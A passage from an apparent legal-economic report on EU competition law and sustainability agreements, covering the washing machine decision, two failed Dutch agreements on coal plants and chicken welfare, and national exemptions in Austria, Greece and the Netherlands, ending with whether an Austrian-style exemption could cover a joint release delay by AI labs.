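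An agreement can beat its target by this much because it worked well or because the target was easy. Factors other than the agreement certainly contributed. Class A machines already made up more than half of washing machine sales in 2002, according to the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Environmental Screening and Evaluation of Energy-using Products (EuP)*. The most remarkable change after that year came in the United Kingdom, where an energy-saving programme subsidised about 800,000 machines a year.

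The Commission did correctly predict that the agreement would steer research towards machines better than class A, although it thought technical limits made such machines unlikely in the medium term. By 2005, machines advertised as A+ were selling widely in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium. The official label had no grade above A, so the makers had agreed among themselves on a threshold for A+ of 0.17 kWh per kilogram.

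CECED had begun to use the same method for other appliances before the approval came. In commitments dated November 1999, nearly all European makers of dishwashers and electric water heaters promised to withdraw their least efficient models. The European Commission (2001) closed its examination of both agreements in November 2001, after concluding that the energy savings and environmental benefits outweighed the restrictions on competition. In the water heater case it sent a comfort letter, an informal notice that it would take no action. In October 2002 the washing machine makers signed a second commitment, to drop the remaining class D machines by the end of 2003 and reach an average of 0.20 kWh per kilogram by 2008. The refrigerator makers signed one as well.

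The refrigerator makers met their commitment but declined to renew it. According to the European Commission's (2009) impact assessment for new refrigerator rules, they declined because imports from China, India and South Korea had grown, and CECED feared it could no longer get every important seller to sign. Those who stayed out could sell cheaper, less efficient models while the signatories bore the cost of improvement, so the industry asked for binding rules.

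ANEC and BEUC, two European consumer associations, wanted binding rules for a different reason. They argued in *Voluntary agreements can only deliver if subject to minimum requirements* (2010) that voluntary agreements attract the better-intentioned firms and miss the ones that cause most of the problems, because nobody has to join and there are no formal sanctions. They wanted any such agreement to cover at least 80% of units sold. The washing machine agreement would have easily met that threshold, which suggests that its near-complete coverage was unusual.

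The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1015/2010* (2010) set binding limits for washing machines. It compares a machine's yearly electricity use with a standard amount, which is 47 kWh for each kilogram of capacity plus 51.7 kWh, or about 381 kWh for a seven-kilo machine. From December 2011 a machine had to use less than 68% of the standard amount (about 259 kWh for a seven-kilo machine), and from December 2013 less than 59% (about 225 kWh). The rules also limited water use. Like the makers in 1997, the Commission relied on existing technology that would lower the combined cost of buying and running a machine, but it could also bind importers and everyone else who sold in the EU, which the makers could not.

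The regulation also allows a rough check on the 1997 promises. It gives the electricity used by washing machines in 2005 as 35 TWh, only 3 TWh below the estimate for 1995. This neither confirms nor refutes the prediction of 7.5 TWh, because many old machines were still running in 2005 and the two figures may not cover the same countries, since ten had joined the EU in 2004. The 2010 rules applied until 28 February 2021, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2010/1015*. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2019/2023* (2019) replaced them.

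### How much authority the decision still has

The decision no longer binds anyone, because it exempted one agreement for a limited time that ended in 2001. The official UK legislation site lists the European Commission's *2000/475/EC* (2000) as revoked. Companies now assess their own agreements, so one that wants to copy the washing machine makers must be ready to prove the kind of figures that the Commission largely accepted from CECED.

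The Commission's reasoning survives, above all one remark about the value of cleaner air. After working out the benefit to society, the Commission added that users would receive a fair share of it even if no individual buyer saved anything. Read literally, this means that benefits to the public can make up for higher prices. Supporters of sustainability agreements can fairly cite the remark, since the Commission has seldom made the point so plainly.

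But the Commission did not need to go that far, because buyers recovered their money within 9 to 40 months and so received their fair share even without counting the cut in carbon dioxide emissions. A lawyer arguing against a new agreement would say that the remark was unnecessary to the decision and that the Commission might have decided differently if the outcome had depended on it. The 2004 guidelines then required the benefits to go to buyers in the market concerned. Rosenboom (2024) explains that the Commission now counts collective benefits only where the people who benefit are substantially the same as the consumers in that market.

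The washing machine agreement could perhaps pass even that test. Most European households owned a machine, so the people who paid more for one were largely the people who breathed the cleaner air. Carbon dioxide is harder to fit in, because it affects people all over the world and people not yet born, most of whom were not buying these machines. Monti included some of them in 2000 when he spoke of the benefit to "current and future generations".

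The decision therefore best supports agreements that also save buyers money. Firms whose customers would pay more and never recover the extra cost can rely only on that one remark.

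## Two Dutch agreements that failed: coal plants and the Chicken of Tomorrow

People who bought a better washing machine got the extra price back through lower electricity bills, but Dutch firms later planned two agreements that would have raised prices without saving buyers any money. Power companies wanted to jointly close five old coal plants as part of a national energy plan that the government had signed. Supermarkets and the poultry industry wanted to replace the cheapest chicken with birds raised in better conditions. The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), the Dutch competition authority, concluded that buyers would lose more than they gained from either agreement. ACM's opinions were not formal decisions, but both agreements failed.

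### Closing five coal plants together

The Dutch government, employers, unions and environmental groups signed the Energy Agreement on 6 September 2013. One clause committed power companies to close five coal plants from the 1980s, three by January 2016 and two by July 2017. The plants made up about 10% of the country's generating capacity. The clause depended on a check under competition law, which the power companies' trade association, Energie-Nederland, requested. ACM published its *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt met betrekking tot de voorgenomen* on 26 September.

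This case looks the most like a joint slowdown by AI labs of all the sustainability cases, since rivals would have agreed to withdraw capacity from the market. Grid operators use the cheapest power stations first, and the most expensive one they need sets the price. Closing five coal plants would mean running more expensive plants more often, which would raise the price of everybody's electricity. The association objected that the companies had only 7% of a north-west European market, and that the Netherlands had far too much capacity. The ACM answered that electricity generation was still a national market, and that prices would rise despite the spare capacity.

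The ACM's estimate came from the Dutch energy research institute ECN, which had used the same model to assess the whole Energy Agreement. ECN assumed that without the clause two of the plants would close in January 2017 and the other three in January 2022, so the clause would have an effect only from 2016 to 2021. In those years it would raise the wholesale price by about 0.9%, which the ACM calculated would cost Dutch electricity users €75 million a year, or €450 million in all.

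Against this the ACM set the value of cleaner air:

| Pollutant | Avoided per year | Value per kilo | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |
| All three | | | about €30 million |

The Netherlands had national ceilings for nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide, so the ACM valued each kilo of emissions avoided at what the country would save on other measures to stay below them. For fine particles, which had no ceiling, it used an estimate of the harm to people's health. Over six years the benefit came to €180 million, well under half the cost.

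The table leaves out the largest saving, 4.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Under the EU's emissions trading system, power stations and heavy industry need an allowance for every tonne they emit, and the EU caps the total number of allowances. If a Dutch plant closes, a steelworks in Germany can buy its unused allowances and emit the same amount. The ACM concluded that the closures would bring no relevant cut in carbon dioxide. It accepted that cheaper allowances would save other firms money, but these savings would be spread over the whole trading area and hardly reach Dutch electricity users.

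The outcome depended on whether the carbon savings counted. The shortfall was €45 million a year, so a value of just under €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide would have closed it. At the €41 to €61 a tonne that the Commission used for washing machines, the carbon savings alone would have been worth €193 million to €287 million a year. But the Commission made its washing machine calculation before emissions trading began in 2005. Under emissions trading, another company can buy the right to emit a tonne that a power station saves.

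The industry also said the companies would invest in offshore wind only if the closures went ahead. Its consultants, Ecorys, added that higher electricity prices would reduce the losses on wind and solar power and save the state €18 million a year in subsidies. The ACM found no direct causal link between the agreement and these benefits, and said €18 million would not have closed the gap. The association also argued that a low allowance price might lead the EU to issue fewer allowances later, which the ACM thought too uncertain to count. In 2018 the EU did decide to cancel part of the surplus. The ACM conceded that its estimates could be wrong in either direction, but said the firms had to prove their case and so could not be given the benefit of the doubt.

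Critics said that the ACM should have judged the Energy Agreement as a whole and that it had undervalued the benefits. In *Private arrangement in Energy Agreement to withdraw production capacity from the market* (2013), ACM board member Henk Don replied that the ACM had asked only whether the people who would pay more for electricity would get enough in return, not whether closing the plants was good for society. In his view, the strict conditions stop producers from choosing a public interest themselves and harming their customers in its name. He wrote that weighing buyers' losses against other people's gains is a political decision, and that the government can impose the result by law.

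### What the government did about the plants

The government took that route. In July 2014, the Dutch economics minister sent parliament a letter on nine alternatives (Minister van Economische Zaken, 2014). Three of them would have improved the balance of costs and benefits, for instance by taking carbon allowances off the market. After informal talks with the ACM and the European Commission, the minister concluded that a better balance would not be enough. Other policies could achieve the same environmental gain, so the companies could not show that their agreement was indispensable.

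The ACM did not examine indispensability in 2013 because it had already rejected the agreement because of its costs. Few agreements would pass under the minister's reasoning, since it rejects an agreement whenever a law is possible, and a state can nearly always pass a law. The washing machine agreement would probably have failed too.

The agreement lapsed, and the government instead planned to require coal plants to turn at least 38% of the energy in their coal into electricity from January 2016 and 40% from July 2017. These were the dates on which the companies had meant to close plants. One owner, Delta, refused to support the government's plan, but a legal standard, unlike an agreement, does not need every owner's consent.

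All five plants closed in 2016 and 2017. In their master's thesis, *Green Agreement in the Electricity Market*, Noviello and Tey (2021) re-examined the ACM's estimate of the price rise and its valuation of the emissions, and concluded that the ACM had probably been wrong to oppose the agreement. They warn that environmental policy can change quickly and make such forecasts inaccurate. However, their conclusion concerns costs and benefits and does not address the minister's argument, which the plants' closure without the agreement tends to support.

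### The Chicken of Tomorrow

In February 2013 Dutch supermarkets, poultry farmers and meat processors agreed that by 2020 a "Chicken of Tomorrow" would replace all standard chicken on supermarket shelves. The birds would be a breed that grows by at most 50 grams a day. They would live about 45 days instead of 40, with 19 birds per square metre of barn instead of 21. They would get more straw, six hours of unbroken darkness a night and fewer antibiotics, and the industry would cut its emissions of ammonia and fine particles. Supermarkets could still sell chicken raised to higher standards. The agreement did not cover butchers and market traders, as well as exports, which made up about 70% of Dutch production.

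On 26 January 2015 the ACM published its analysis, partly to give other firms a worked example. It found that the agreement restricted competition because shoppers could no longer buy standard chicken in the supermarkets that sold about 95% of all chicken bought by Dutch consumers. Importers would also lose these customers unless their chicken met the new conditions, so Article 101 applied as well as Dutch law.

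For the exemption, the ACM had to put a price on a benefit that shoppers cannot see or taste and that saves them no money. It used willingness to pay, the extra amount a consumer would give for the improvement. The underlying study, *Economische effecten van 'Kip van Morgen'* (Mulder, Zomer and colleagues, 2014), relied mainly on a choice experiment, which is more like shopping than a survey that asks people directly what they would pay. In such surveys, people easily name a sum that they would never spend.

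Members of 1,603 households first read about the living conditions of different kinds of chicken. Each then answered 15 questions, choosing between two chickens or neither. The chickens differed in seven respects:

- how long the bird lived
- whether it could go outside
- how many birds shared a square metre
- whether slaughterhouses always stunned it fully
- whether few or many people bought this type
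- whether the market, a collective agreement or the government looked after welfare
- the price, from €4 to €12 for 500 grams of fillet.

The researchers assumed that people pick the option with the highest score, where the score is a weighted sum of the features plus a random element. They estimated the weights that best explained the choices. Dividing a feature's weight by the price's weight gives the feature's value in euros. Each extra euro lowered the score by 0.284 and access to the outdoors raised it by 0.625, so outdoor access was worth 0.625 ÷ 0.284, or €2.20 for 500 grams.

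The Chicken of Tomorrow would still live indoors, and slaughterhouses would stun it as before. It differed from the standard chicken in only two of the features tested. For 500 grams of chicken, five more days of life were worth 11.5 cents to consumers, and two fewer birds per square metre were worth 22.5 cents. The total was 34 cents, or 68 cents a kilo.

| | Euros per kilo of fillet |
|---|---|
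| Animal welfare | 0.68 |
| Less ammonia and fine particles | 0.14 |
| Public health | 0.00 |
| Total benefit | 0.82 |
| Extra cost | 1.46 |
| Net loss to the buyer | 0.64 |

Public health scored zero because poultry farmers had already cut their use of antibiotics below the agreement's target. The 14 cents for cleaner air is an average over 2015 to 2020, when the emission limits were still tightening. For 2020 alone, the figure would have been 23 cents, which would not have changed the result.

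Mulder and colleagues also tried other methods, and the buyer lost under every one. The loss fell to 40 cents a kilo when people had to choose one of the chickens, and rose to €1.07 when they were asked directly what they would pay.

### The remaining conditions

The ACM concluded that the agreement brought no net benefit, so it failed the first condition and therefore the second. It then discussed the other two conditions as guidance for firms.

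The supermarkets argued that the agreement was indispensable mainly because of a first-mover disadvantage, in which a chain that drops cheap chicken on its own loses customers to the chains that still sell it. The ACM did not see this happening. Supermarkets already competed on animal welfare, and many sold chicken with the Better Life label of the Dutch animal protection society, which awards one to three stars. People in the survey were willing to pay almost €12 a kilo extra for one-star chicken, while shops charged only about €3 extra, yet few people bought it. The ACM inferred that shops were explaining the product badly and that better information could achieve much of the agreement's aim.

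Alternatively, people may have overstated what they would pay. If so, they may have overstated the 68 cents too, and the agreement would have been an even worse bargain for them than the ACM thought.

On the last condition, the ACM had doubts but did not rule out that enough competition would remain. Anybody who wanted standard chicken would have had to buy it from a butcher, market stall or small supermarket outside the agreement, and these sold only about 5% of the total. But the big chains would still have competed on price and on chicken raised to higher standards.

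### Shoppers and citizens

The competition economist van der Veer (2015), in *Valuing Sustainability?*, called the analysis useful guidance for the future. Bos, van den Belt and Feindt (2018), in *Animal welfare, consumer welfare, and competition law*, object to the whole approach. They argue that people have one role as consumers and another as citizens, so someone may buy the cheapest chicken fillet and still vote for a party that wants to ban it. This can be consistent, because one shopper's choice does almost nothing for chickens, while a ban applies to everyone. They also object that the ACM's method counts an animal's suffering only as far as buyers would pay to relieve it.

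The experiment gives the critics some support. People would pay 75 cents more for 500 grams if many others bought the same type of chicken. Compared with relying on the market, they would pay 71 cents more if a collective agreement protected welfare and 57 cents more if government rules did. Mulder and colleagues raised the possibility of a social dilemma, in which each person will pay only if others do. But they added nothing to the agreement's value for this, because many people already bought standard chicken and they assumed that the government would go on supervising welfare. If they had counted the agreement as a collective arrangement replacing government rules, its value would have risen by about 28 cents a kilo to €1.10, still less than the cost of €1.46.

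The cost figure is easier to attack. Peter van Horne, the poultry economist who calculated it, told members of parliament that the ACM had misused it, according to Pluimveeweb's *Kritiek op ACM-rapport Kip van Morgen*. The €1.46 was the extra cost to supermarkets, which would not necessarily pass on all of it. The figure also assigned the whole cost of the better chicken to the fillet, which is only 16% of the bird's live weight. The ACM's result depends heavily on both assumptions. If 56% or less of the cost had been added to the price of fillet, the agreement would have at least broken even for fillet buyers, although people who bought legs and wings might then have paid more too.

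Van Horne also thought the ACM undervalued the gain in welfare, because consumers lack the knowledge to judge it. He said that experts in Wageningen, the Dutch centre for farm research, were much more positive than the public. Yet the Wageningen welfare experts whom Mulder and colleagues consulted expected a slight improvement at best. More than half of standard chickens had moderate to severe trouble walking, and the experts thought the new birds would have as much trouble or slightly less. The campaign groups Wakker Dier and Foodwatch called the industry's steps greenwashing and asked for legislation. Another group, Natuur & Milieu, defended the agreement as a first step that would lead to others.

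The ACM's chairman, Chris Fonteijn, answered that chicken welfare was a matter for policymakers, much as Don had said of the coal plants. This is a good reply to the argument about citizens, since citizens decide such things through parliament. It is weaker when production can move abroad. A representative of Dutch farmers warned the same hearing that a stricter legal minimum would close Dutch farms and shift their output to other countries. The supermarkets' agreement would have avoided some of this because it covered all the chicken they bought, including imports.

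Bos and colleagues also criticise the initiative for involving only the food industry, and not the animal protection or consumer organisations that could have helped define the public interest. An advisory council of employers, unions and independent experts proposed that the government define such interests and then let firms regulate themselves within set conditions. Dutch policy later became more permissive towards sustainability agreements.

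### What supermarkets did without the agreement

The agreement was to have taken full effect in 2020. In August of that year, ACM's *Welzijn kip van nu en 'Kip van Morgen'* (2020) compared the standard chicken sold by supermarket chains that held 97% of the market with the terms of 2013. Nearly all of it met those terms, and most of it exceeded them.

| | Birds per square metre | Days of life |
|---|---|---|
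| Standard chicken, 2013 | 21 | 40 |
| Chicken of Tomorrow | 19 | 45 |
| Albert Heijn's basic chicken, 2020 | 15–16 | 49 |
| Jumbo's basic chicken, 2020 | 13.5 | 49 |
| Better Life, one star, 2020 | 12 | 56 |

Every chain replaced the fast-growing breed during 2016 and 2017, well before the agreement's deadline. Chicken with a Better Life or organic label rose from 11% of fresh chicken sold in supermarkets in 2014 to 21% in 2018, then fell to 19.4% in 2019. One-star fillet cost €2.36 a kilo more than unlabelled fillet that year, so some shoppers were paying a larger premium than the €1.46 the agreement would have cost them, though for a bigger improvement.

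These figures do not show that the survey was right or that the chickens lived well. If people had valued one-star chicken at almost €12 a kilo extra, far more than a fifth of the market would have gone to labelled chicken at that price. Wageningen researchers found that chickens raised for the supermarkets' own varieties were still too crowded to avoid frustration. The 65 to 70% of birds that Dutch farmers raised for export and catering were still fast-growing, though the agreement would not have covered exports.

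The ACM concluded that the agreement had probably not been necessary, because individual supermarkets had enough reason to improve welfare on their own. It also credited the animal protection society, whose label had covered chicken since 2007, and suggested that an independent label can be an effective alternative to a restrictive agreement. This is stronger evidence about indispensability than most cases offer, because authorities rarely see how a market develops after they block an agreement.

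The Chicken of Tomorrow is still weaker evidence than it looks that sustainability gains do not need an agreement. The ACM acknowledged that it could not know what would have happened if it had approved the agreement, and that progress might have been faster or gone further. Consumer tastes or other conditions may have changed in ways nobody could foresee in 2013. Wakker Dier had also been publicly shaming supermarkets that sold cheap chicken, and that pressure may be missing in markets that customers and campaigners watch less closely. The ACM warned against assuming that other sustainability gains would come about without an agreement.

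Supermarkets may have kept to the spirit of the agreement after it failed, a possibility the ACM also raised. Bos and colleagues report that by July 2017 every chain had its own brand based on the Chicken of Tomorrow, and they think the shared concept helped to standardise better practice. If so, the rivals' joint plan contributed to the improvement, which is then poor evidence that competition alone would have been enough. The supermarkets might also have had a legal problem, since the Commission had treated similar conduct by the washing machine makers as an agreement.

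## National exemptions and supervision rules in Austria, Greece and the Netherlands

The Dutch coal and chicken agreements failed mainly on the fair share condition, because buyers would have lost more than they gained. Three EU countries have since tried to make that condition less of an obstacle. Austria's parliament changed the law so that buyers count as compensated if an agreement does enough for the environment. The Greek competition authority lets firms try out a plan under its supervision and can promise in writing not to take action against them. The ACM, the Dutch authority that had opposed both agreements, announced which kinds of sustainability agreement it will not take action against.

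None of these countries can change Article 101, which applies alongside national law to any agreement that may affect trade between Member States. The agreements AI labs want to make almost certainly meet that condition.

### Austria: a fair share by law

Austria's Cartel Act has its own ban on restrictive agreements and an exemption, both worded almost exactly like Article 101. A new sentence in section 2(1) took effect on 10 September 2021. In the English text of the Austrian Federal Competition Authority's *Federal Cartel Act 2005* (2026), consumers "shall also be deemed to enjoy a fair share of the benefits" of an agreement "if those benefits contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy". Austria has since amended the Act, most recently in April 2026, but has kept the sentence.

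The paint makers from the discussion of the 2004 guidelines illustrate the effect of the Austrian sentence. Suppose they sell a million tins a year and agree to give up a solvent that poisons a river. Each tin then costs one euro more, and the cleaner water is worth €1.5 million a year to villagers downstream, few of whom buy the paint. On the Commission's 2004 reading, nearly all of that €1.5 million is excluded and the agreement fails, whereas under the Austrian sentence all of it counts.

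Lawyers call such a rule a fiction. Opponents can usually rebut a presumption with evidence, but a fiction would apply even if they proved that the people who bought the paint gained nothing.

The rest of the exemption is intact. The authority set out how it would apply the new rule in guidelines published under its German name, the Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde's *Leitlinien zur Anwendung von § 2 Abs 1 KartG auf Nachhaltigkeitskooperationen* (2022). Firms must still prove five things:

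1. The agreement produces an efficiency gain, meaning a better use of scarce resources. Less environmental damage can be such a gain.
2. The gain contributes to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy.
3. The contribution is substantial.
4. The restrictions are indispensable to it.
5. Enough competition remains for a substantial part of the products concerned.

A contribution is substantial if the ecological gains, counted for society as a whole, at least make up for the harm to competition in the affected market. The paint agreement passes because the clean water is worth €1.5 million, more than the €1 million that buyers lose. If the water were worth only €800,000, the agreement would fail. The new rule settles who has to benefit, but firms still have to show how large the benefit is. The authority explains the logic with a standard idea from economics. The villagers could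 in theory repay the paint buyers in full and still be better off, although nobody requires them to.

Firms do not always need exact figures. If an agreement's benefits clearly outweigh its harm, a reasoned description may be enough, and in some cases the authority accepts a rough calculation based on existing studies. If the balance is unclear, firms have to estimate both the benefits and the harm, usually in money. They cannot rely on their own opinion of what the public values.

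The authority applies the indispensability test strictly. It disregards any gain that competition would have produced anyway, and an agreement normally fails the test if it only helps firms do what the law already requires. Firms can answer this objection by showing that none of them could afford to move first. But if the agreement only makes the gain cheaper to achieve, they cannot use the new sentence and must prove a fair share for buyers in the ordinary way.

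### What the Austrian rule leaves out

The exemption covers only ecological aims, such as protecting the climate, cutting pollution, reusing materials and preserving biodiversity. The authority excludes social aims, and Austria's contribution to the OECD's *Out-of-Market Efficiencies in Competition Enforcement* (2023) also excludes animal welfare unless it helps the environment. An agreement that improves one part of the environment but significantly harms another does not qualify either.

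Austria's legislators intended the exemption for agreements with an "innovative step", so ordinary cartels that fix prices or simply cut output do not qualify, even if lower output reduces emissions. That would have been a problem for the Dutch power companies. The benefits of their agreement would also have been too small, because the Austrian authority treats carbon savings under emissions trading much as the ACM did, and the other air-quality gains were worth less than the increase in electricity bills.

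The Chicken of Tomorrow would have done worse, since its only ecological benefit, cleaner air, was worth about a tenth of the extra cost.

The treatment of future benefits is more generous, as gains for later generations can count. The authority mentions irreversible environmental damage as a case where this may be appropriate. However, the timing of the gain should normally be certain or at least foreseeable, and firms cannot rely on a sustainability goal if it is uncertain whether the agreement will achieve it. These conditions are a sensible protection against greenwashing, but they would exclude many agreements meant to prevent an unlikely disaster.

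Firms seem to have made almost no use of the exemption. In its 2022 public consultation, the authority asked for examples of agreements that might need the new rule and had difficulty finding any. In February 2025 the Austrian law firm site eh.at (2025) reported no known published decision by the authority on a sustainability agreement, and none appears to have followed by late 2026. However, BMK's *Kartellrechtliche Beurteilung der Green Finance Alliance* (2024), a legal opinion for the Austrian climate ministry, includes the exemption among the rules relevant to a climate initiative for banks and insurers.

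The exemption may be useful even though it has not been used, because the authority holds informal talks with firms, and a plan that it helps to redesign may never need a formal decision. But in 2023 Austria gave a more awkward explanation for its lack of use, involving Article 3 of Regulation 1/2003.

### Greece: a letter and a supervised trial

Greece also changed its statute, but its rule extends beyond the environment. *Green Rules, Fragmented Fields* (Galli and Santoni, 2026) describes Greece as a unique case among the several European countries it compares. Since 2022, Article 37A of the Greek competition law has allowed the Hellenic Competition Commission to accept a restrictive plan on any public-interest ground. The rule covers both agreements between firms and the conduct of a single dominant firm.

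A company that wants this protection submits its plan before carrying it out. If the authority finds that the public interest justifies the plan, it can issue a No-Action Letter, in which it says it will not act against the plan as long as the facts stay the same. The letter is not a binding exemption. It is useful mainly because the company learns the national enforcer's view before spending money.

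In 2022, the authority also launched a sandbox for sustainable development, a setting in which companies can try something out under supervision. A company submits its proposal through an online platform, and the authority examines whether it raises competition problems. If it does, the authority can still allow it on public-interest grounds, and the No-Action Letter can set out how the authority will supervise the project.

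The protection therefore lasts as long as the facts stay the same, rather than for a fixed term. This suits a project such as shared recycling bins, where little changes from year to year. If the participants later take over half the market, or the extra cost to customers doubles, they lose the protection.

A supervised trial could spare an authority from having to estimate from a survey what people would pay, as the ACM did in the chicken case. The authority could watch actual prices and sales for some months and end the arrangement if customers lost too much. Trials work best for agreements that firms can easily undo. There seems to be little public record of completed projects, though, so the Greek sandbox is better evidence of what an authority can offer than of how well the sandbox works.

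### The Netherlands: from draft guidelines to a promise

The ACM became much more open to sustainability agreements a few years after its chicken analysis. It published draft guidelines on them on 9 July 2020 and a second draft on 26 January 2021, according to Colangelo's *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements*.

In these drafts the ACM distinguished agreements that reduce environmental damage, such as carbon emissions from a factory, from other sustainability agreements. For the environmental agreements, it was prepared to count benefits to all citizens, even if buyers were not fully compensated for their losses. It argued that people who buy a polluting product help to cause the pollution, so it can be fair for them to bear some of the cost of stopping it, and that they also benefit from the cleaner air. The agreement should also help efficiently to meet an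 environmental standard or a concrete public policy goal, so that firms could not invent a public interest of their own.

The drafts addressed part of Bos and colleagues' criticism of the chicken analysis by giving weight to what people want as citizens. But they would not have helped the chicken agreement, because animal welfare did not count as environmental damage. The parties to the coal agreement would still have had to show that its benefits exceeded its costs.

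The ACM never finalized the drafts. The Commission took a narrower approach to collective benefits in its 2023 guidelines, and on 4 October 2023 the ACM replaced the drafts with a policy rule, a public statement of how it uses its enforcement powers. The ACM now refers firms to the Commission's guidelines for the legal test. The policy rule describes agreements that the ACM sees no reason to investigate further, and does not reinterpret the fair share condition.

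One group of agreements helps firms comply with binding sustainability rules. Galli and Santoni point out that the ACM includes national rules, whereas the Commission's equivalent protection covers only international treaties. If some growers keep using a pesticide that the Dutch parliament has banned, garden centres that agree not to buy plants treated with it are helping to enforce the ban.

The ACM's approach to the other group keeps some of the reasoning in the drafts. The ACM will not investigate an agreement against environmental damage further if it seems plausible at first sight that the agreement is necessary, that its benefits sufficiently outweigh the harm to competition, and that buyers in the market receive an appreciable part of those benefits. This does not mean the ACM has found that buyers are fully compensated, only that it has decided to spend its time on other cases, as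 any enforcer with a limited budget must.

Firms can also ask the ACM for an informal opinion. If they explain their plan openly and follow the guidance in good faith, the ACM will not fine them, even if it later concludes that the agreement was unlawful. In April 2026, Belgium's authority similarly promised not to open proceedings against firms that had submitted their agreement and followed its advice.

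### Agreements the ACM let through

The ACM gave informal opinions while its drafts were still under discussion, and energy companies were among the first to request one. The international law firm CMS (2023) notes that the authority supported two energy initiatives in which competitors worked together towards sustainability goals.

In a 2022 ACM energy case, Dutch electricity and gas network operators wanted to use a common carbon price when choosing between investments. An operator might, for example, choose between cheap equipment that wastes a lot of energy and more expensive equipment that wastes less. Pricing the emissions makes the cleaner equipment more attractive, although customers may pay slightly more in network charges. The agreement did not cover what the operators charged customers, and each remained responsible for its own network.

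In 2022 the ACM also gave its opinion on a plan by Shell and TotalEnergies that restricted competition more directly. The two companies wanted to store carbon dioxide from industry in empty gas fields under the North Sea. They would jointly offer storage and set its price, but only for the first 20% of the capacity of the pipeline carrying the carbon dioxide. Above that, they would have to compete. The ACM accepted that the project needed enough committed customers to get started.

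Joint pricing is normally among the most serious restrictions of competition, so this opinion shows how much the design of an agreement matters. The restriction covered only the start of a new service, and the customers who paid the joint price would get storage they might otherwise not have had. The opinion is therefore weak evidence that the ACM would accept losses for buyers in return for benefits to society, and even weaker evidence that it would accept a joint slowdown, in which companies hold back a service that customers already want.

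The ACM has continued to use the informal route since the policy rule. eh.at reports that in 2024 the ACM had no competition concerns about an industry-wide sustainability standard that the trade association for online shops wanted to introduce.

### Article 3 of Regulation 1/2003

All these rules exist inside a system that the EU designed to stop Member States from applying their own competition law to cross-border agreements as they please. Article 3 of Regulation 1/2003 connects national law to Article 101. For an agreement between competitors, the analysis goes like this:

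1. The authority or court asks whether the agreement may affect trade between Member States.
2. If it cannot, Article 101 does not apply, and national law alone decides whether the agreement is lawful.
3. If it can, Article 3(1) requires any national authority or court that applies its own cartel law to apply Article 101 as well.
4. If Article 101 allows the agreement, Article 3(2) prevents national competition law from banning it.
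5. If the agreement breaches Article 101, it is unlawful and void whatever national law provides, because EU law takes precedence.

An exemption in national law can therefore make a difference only at the second step.

| The agreement | Under Article 101 | What the Austrian exemption can do |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot affect trade between Member States | Not covered | Make it lawful |
| May affect trade and complies with Article 101 | Lawful | Nothing, because the firms do not need it |
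| May affect trade and breaches Article 101 | Void | Nothing, because it cannot save the agreement |

The test for an effect on trade is easy to meet, because it requires only that the agreement could appreciably change the pattern of trade, not proof that exports have fallen. The Bundeswettbewerbsbehörde warns that an agreement may do so if it covers all or a substantial part of Austria, concerns markets in several Member States, or involves firms from different Member States. Even a purely Austrian agreement can make it harder for a German supplier to enter the market.

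The Commission's 2004 guidelines presume that an agreement has no appreciable effect on trade if the parties have no more than 5% of any affected market and no more than €40 million in combined annual EU sales of the products concerned. Firms that exceed either figure lose the presumption but can still argue that their market is purely local.

Austria wrote in the OECD paper that it had found few practical cases in which its exemption was both available and necessary. It said that two of its own legislators' examples, less packaging for detergents and cars that emit less carbon dioxide, would almost certainly fall under EU law. Small regional schemes often do not need the exemption. Austrian law already exempts competitors with a combined market share of at most 10% if they do not aim to fix prices, restrict output or share out the market, and other schemes may be allowed because they save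 customers money.

The exemption could still decide a few cases that are too large for the 10% rule but too local to affect trade between Member States. Ready-mixed concrete hardens within hours, so a plant sells only to building sites nearby. If three producers with 60% of a market deep inside Austria agreed to switch to low-carbon cement, their agreement would perhaps be such a case, though it is hard to think of many others.

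Zelger (2022), in *The new sustainability exemption according to § 2(1) Austrian Cartel Act*, called the legislators' decision bold in view of Regulation 1/2003 and asked whether the exemption was a European spearhead or "born to fail". So far, "born to fail" looks closer to how the exemption has fared in practice. But the legislators also wanted to influence the debate in Europe, and the exemption did give other countries a worked example of a different fair share test.

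The same limit applies to the Greek letters and the Dutch policy rule, even though neither is an exemption from Article 101. An authority's promise covers only its own conduct and does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. Customers can still sue for damages, a party can still argue in court that the agreement is void, and the Commission can still investigate.

In 1996 the Austrian Cartel Court classified a tariff arrangement among freight forwarders as a minor cartel, and the forwarders' lawyers considered it safe. In *Schenker* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a firm that breaches Article 101 cannot escape a fine because legal advice or a national authority's decision misled it. It reasoned that national authorities have no power to declare that an agreement complies with Article 101, so such a statement cannot give firms a legitimate expectation. A Dutch or Greek letter therefore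 probably protects a firm well against the authority that signed it, but much less against anyone else.

### An Austrian exemption for AI safety

The present Austrian exemption would not cover an agreement among AI labs, because preventing cyberattacks or biological weapons is not an ecological aim. Suppose Austria added another sentence, under which consumers also receive a fair share if the benefits contribute substantially to the safe development of AI. Suppose several frontier labs then agreed to wait 90 days before releasing any much stronger model.

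First, the labs' agreement would clearly be capable of affecting trade between Member States, because the labs sell the same services online in every Member State, most of them are based outside Austria, and their EU sales are far above €40 million. An Austrian court that applied the new sentence would therefore have to apply Article 101 too.

A judge might well find a restriction by object, because the labs would have agreed to limit technical development. Even if the judge looked at effects instead, a joint delay by the leading companies would probably harm competition appreciably.

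The labs would then need an exemption under Article 101(3), where the Austrian sentence would not apply. If 10 million subscribers in the EU each valued the better model at €5 a month, a 90-day delay would cost them about €150 million. Austria has about 2% of the EU's population, so about €3 million of that loss would fall on Austrians. Austria's Cartel Act could treat those Austrians as compensated. Under Article 101, the labs would still have to prove that subscribers across the market received enough to make up for the €150 million, and that the agreement met the three other conditions.

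If the labs could prove it, they would not need the Austrian exemption. Otherwise, the agreement would be void in Austria as well, and the Commission could fine them.

The labs could not solve this by limiting the agreement to Austria. Agreeing to release a model later in Austria than in Germany would separate the Austrian market from the others, and that kind of effect on trade brings in Article 101. It would also do nothing for safety, because someone in Germany could still use the model to help attack a power grid.

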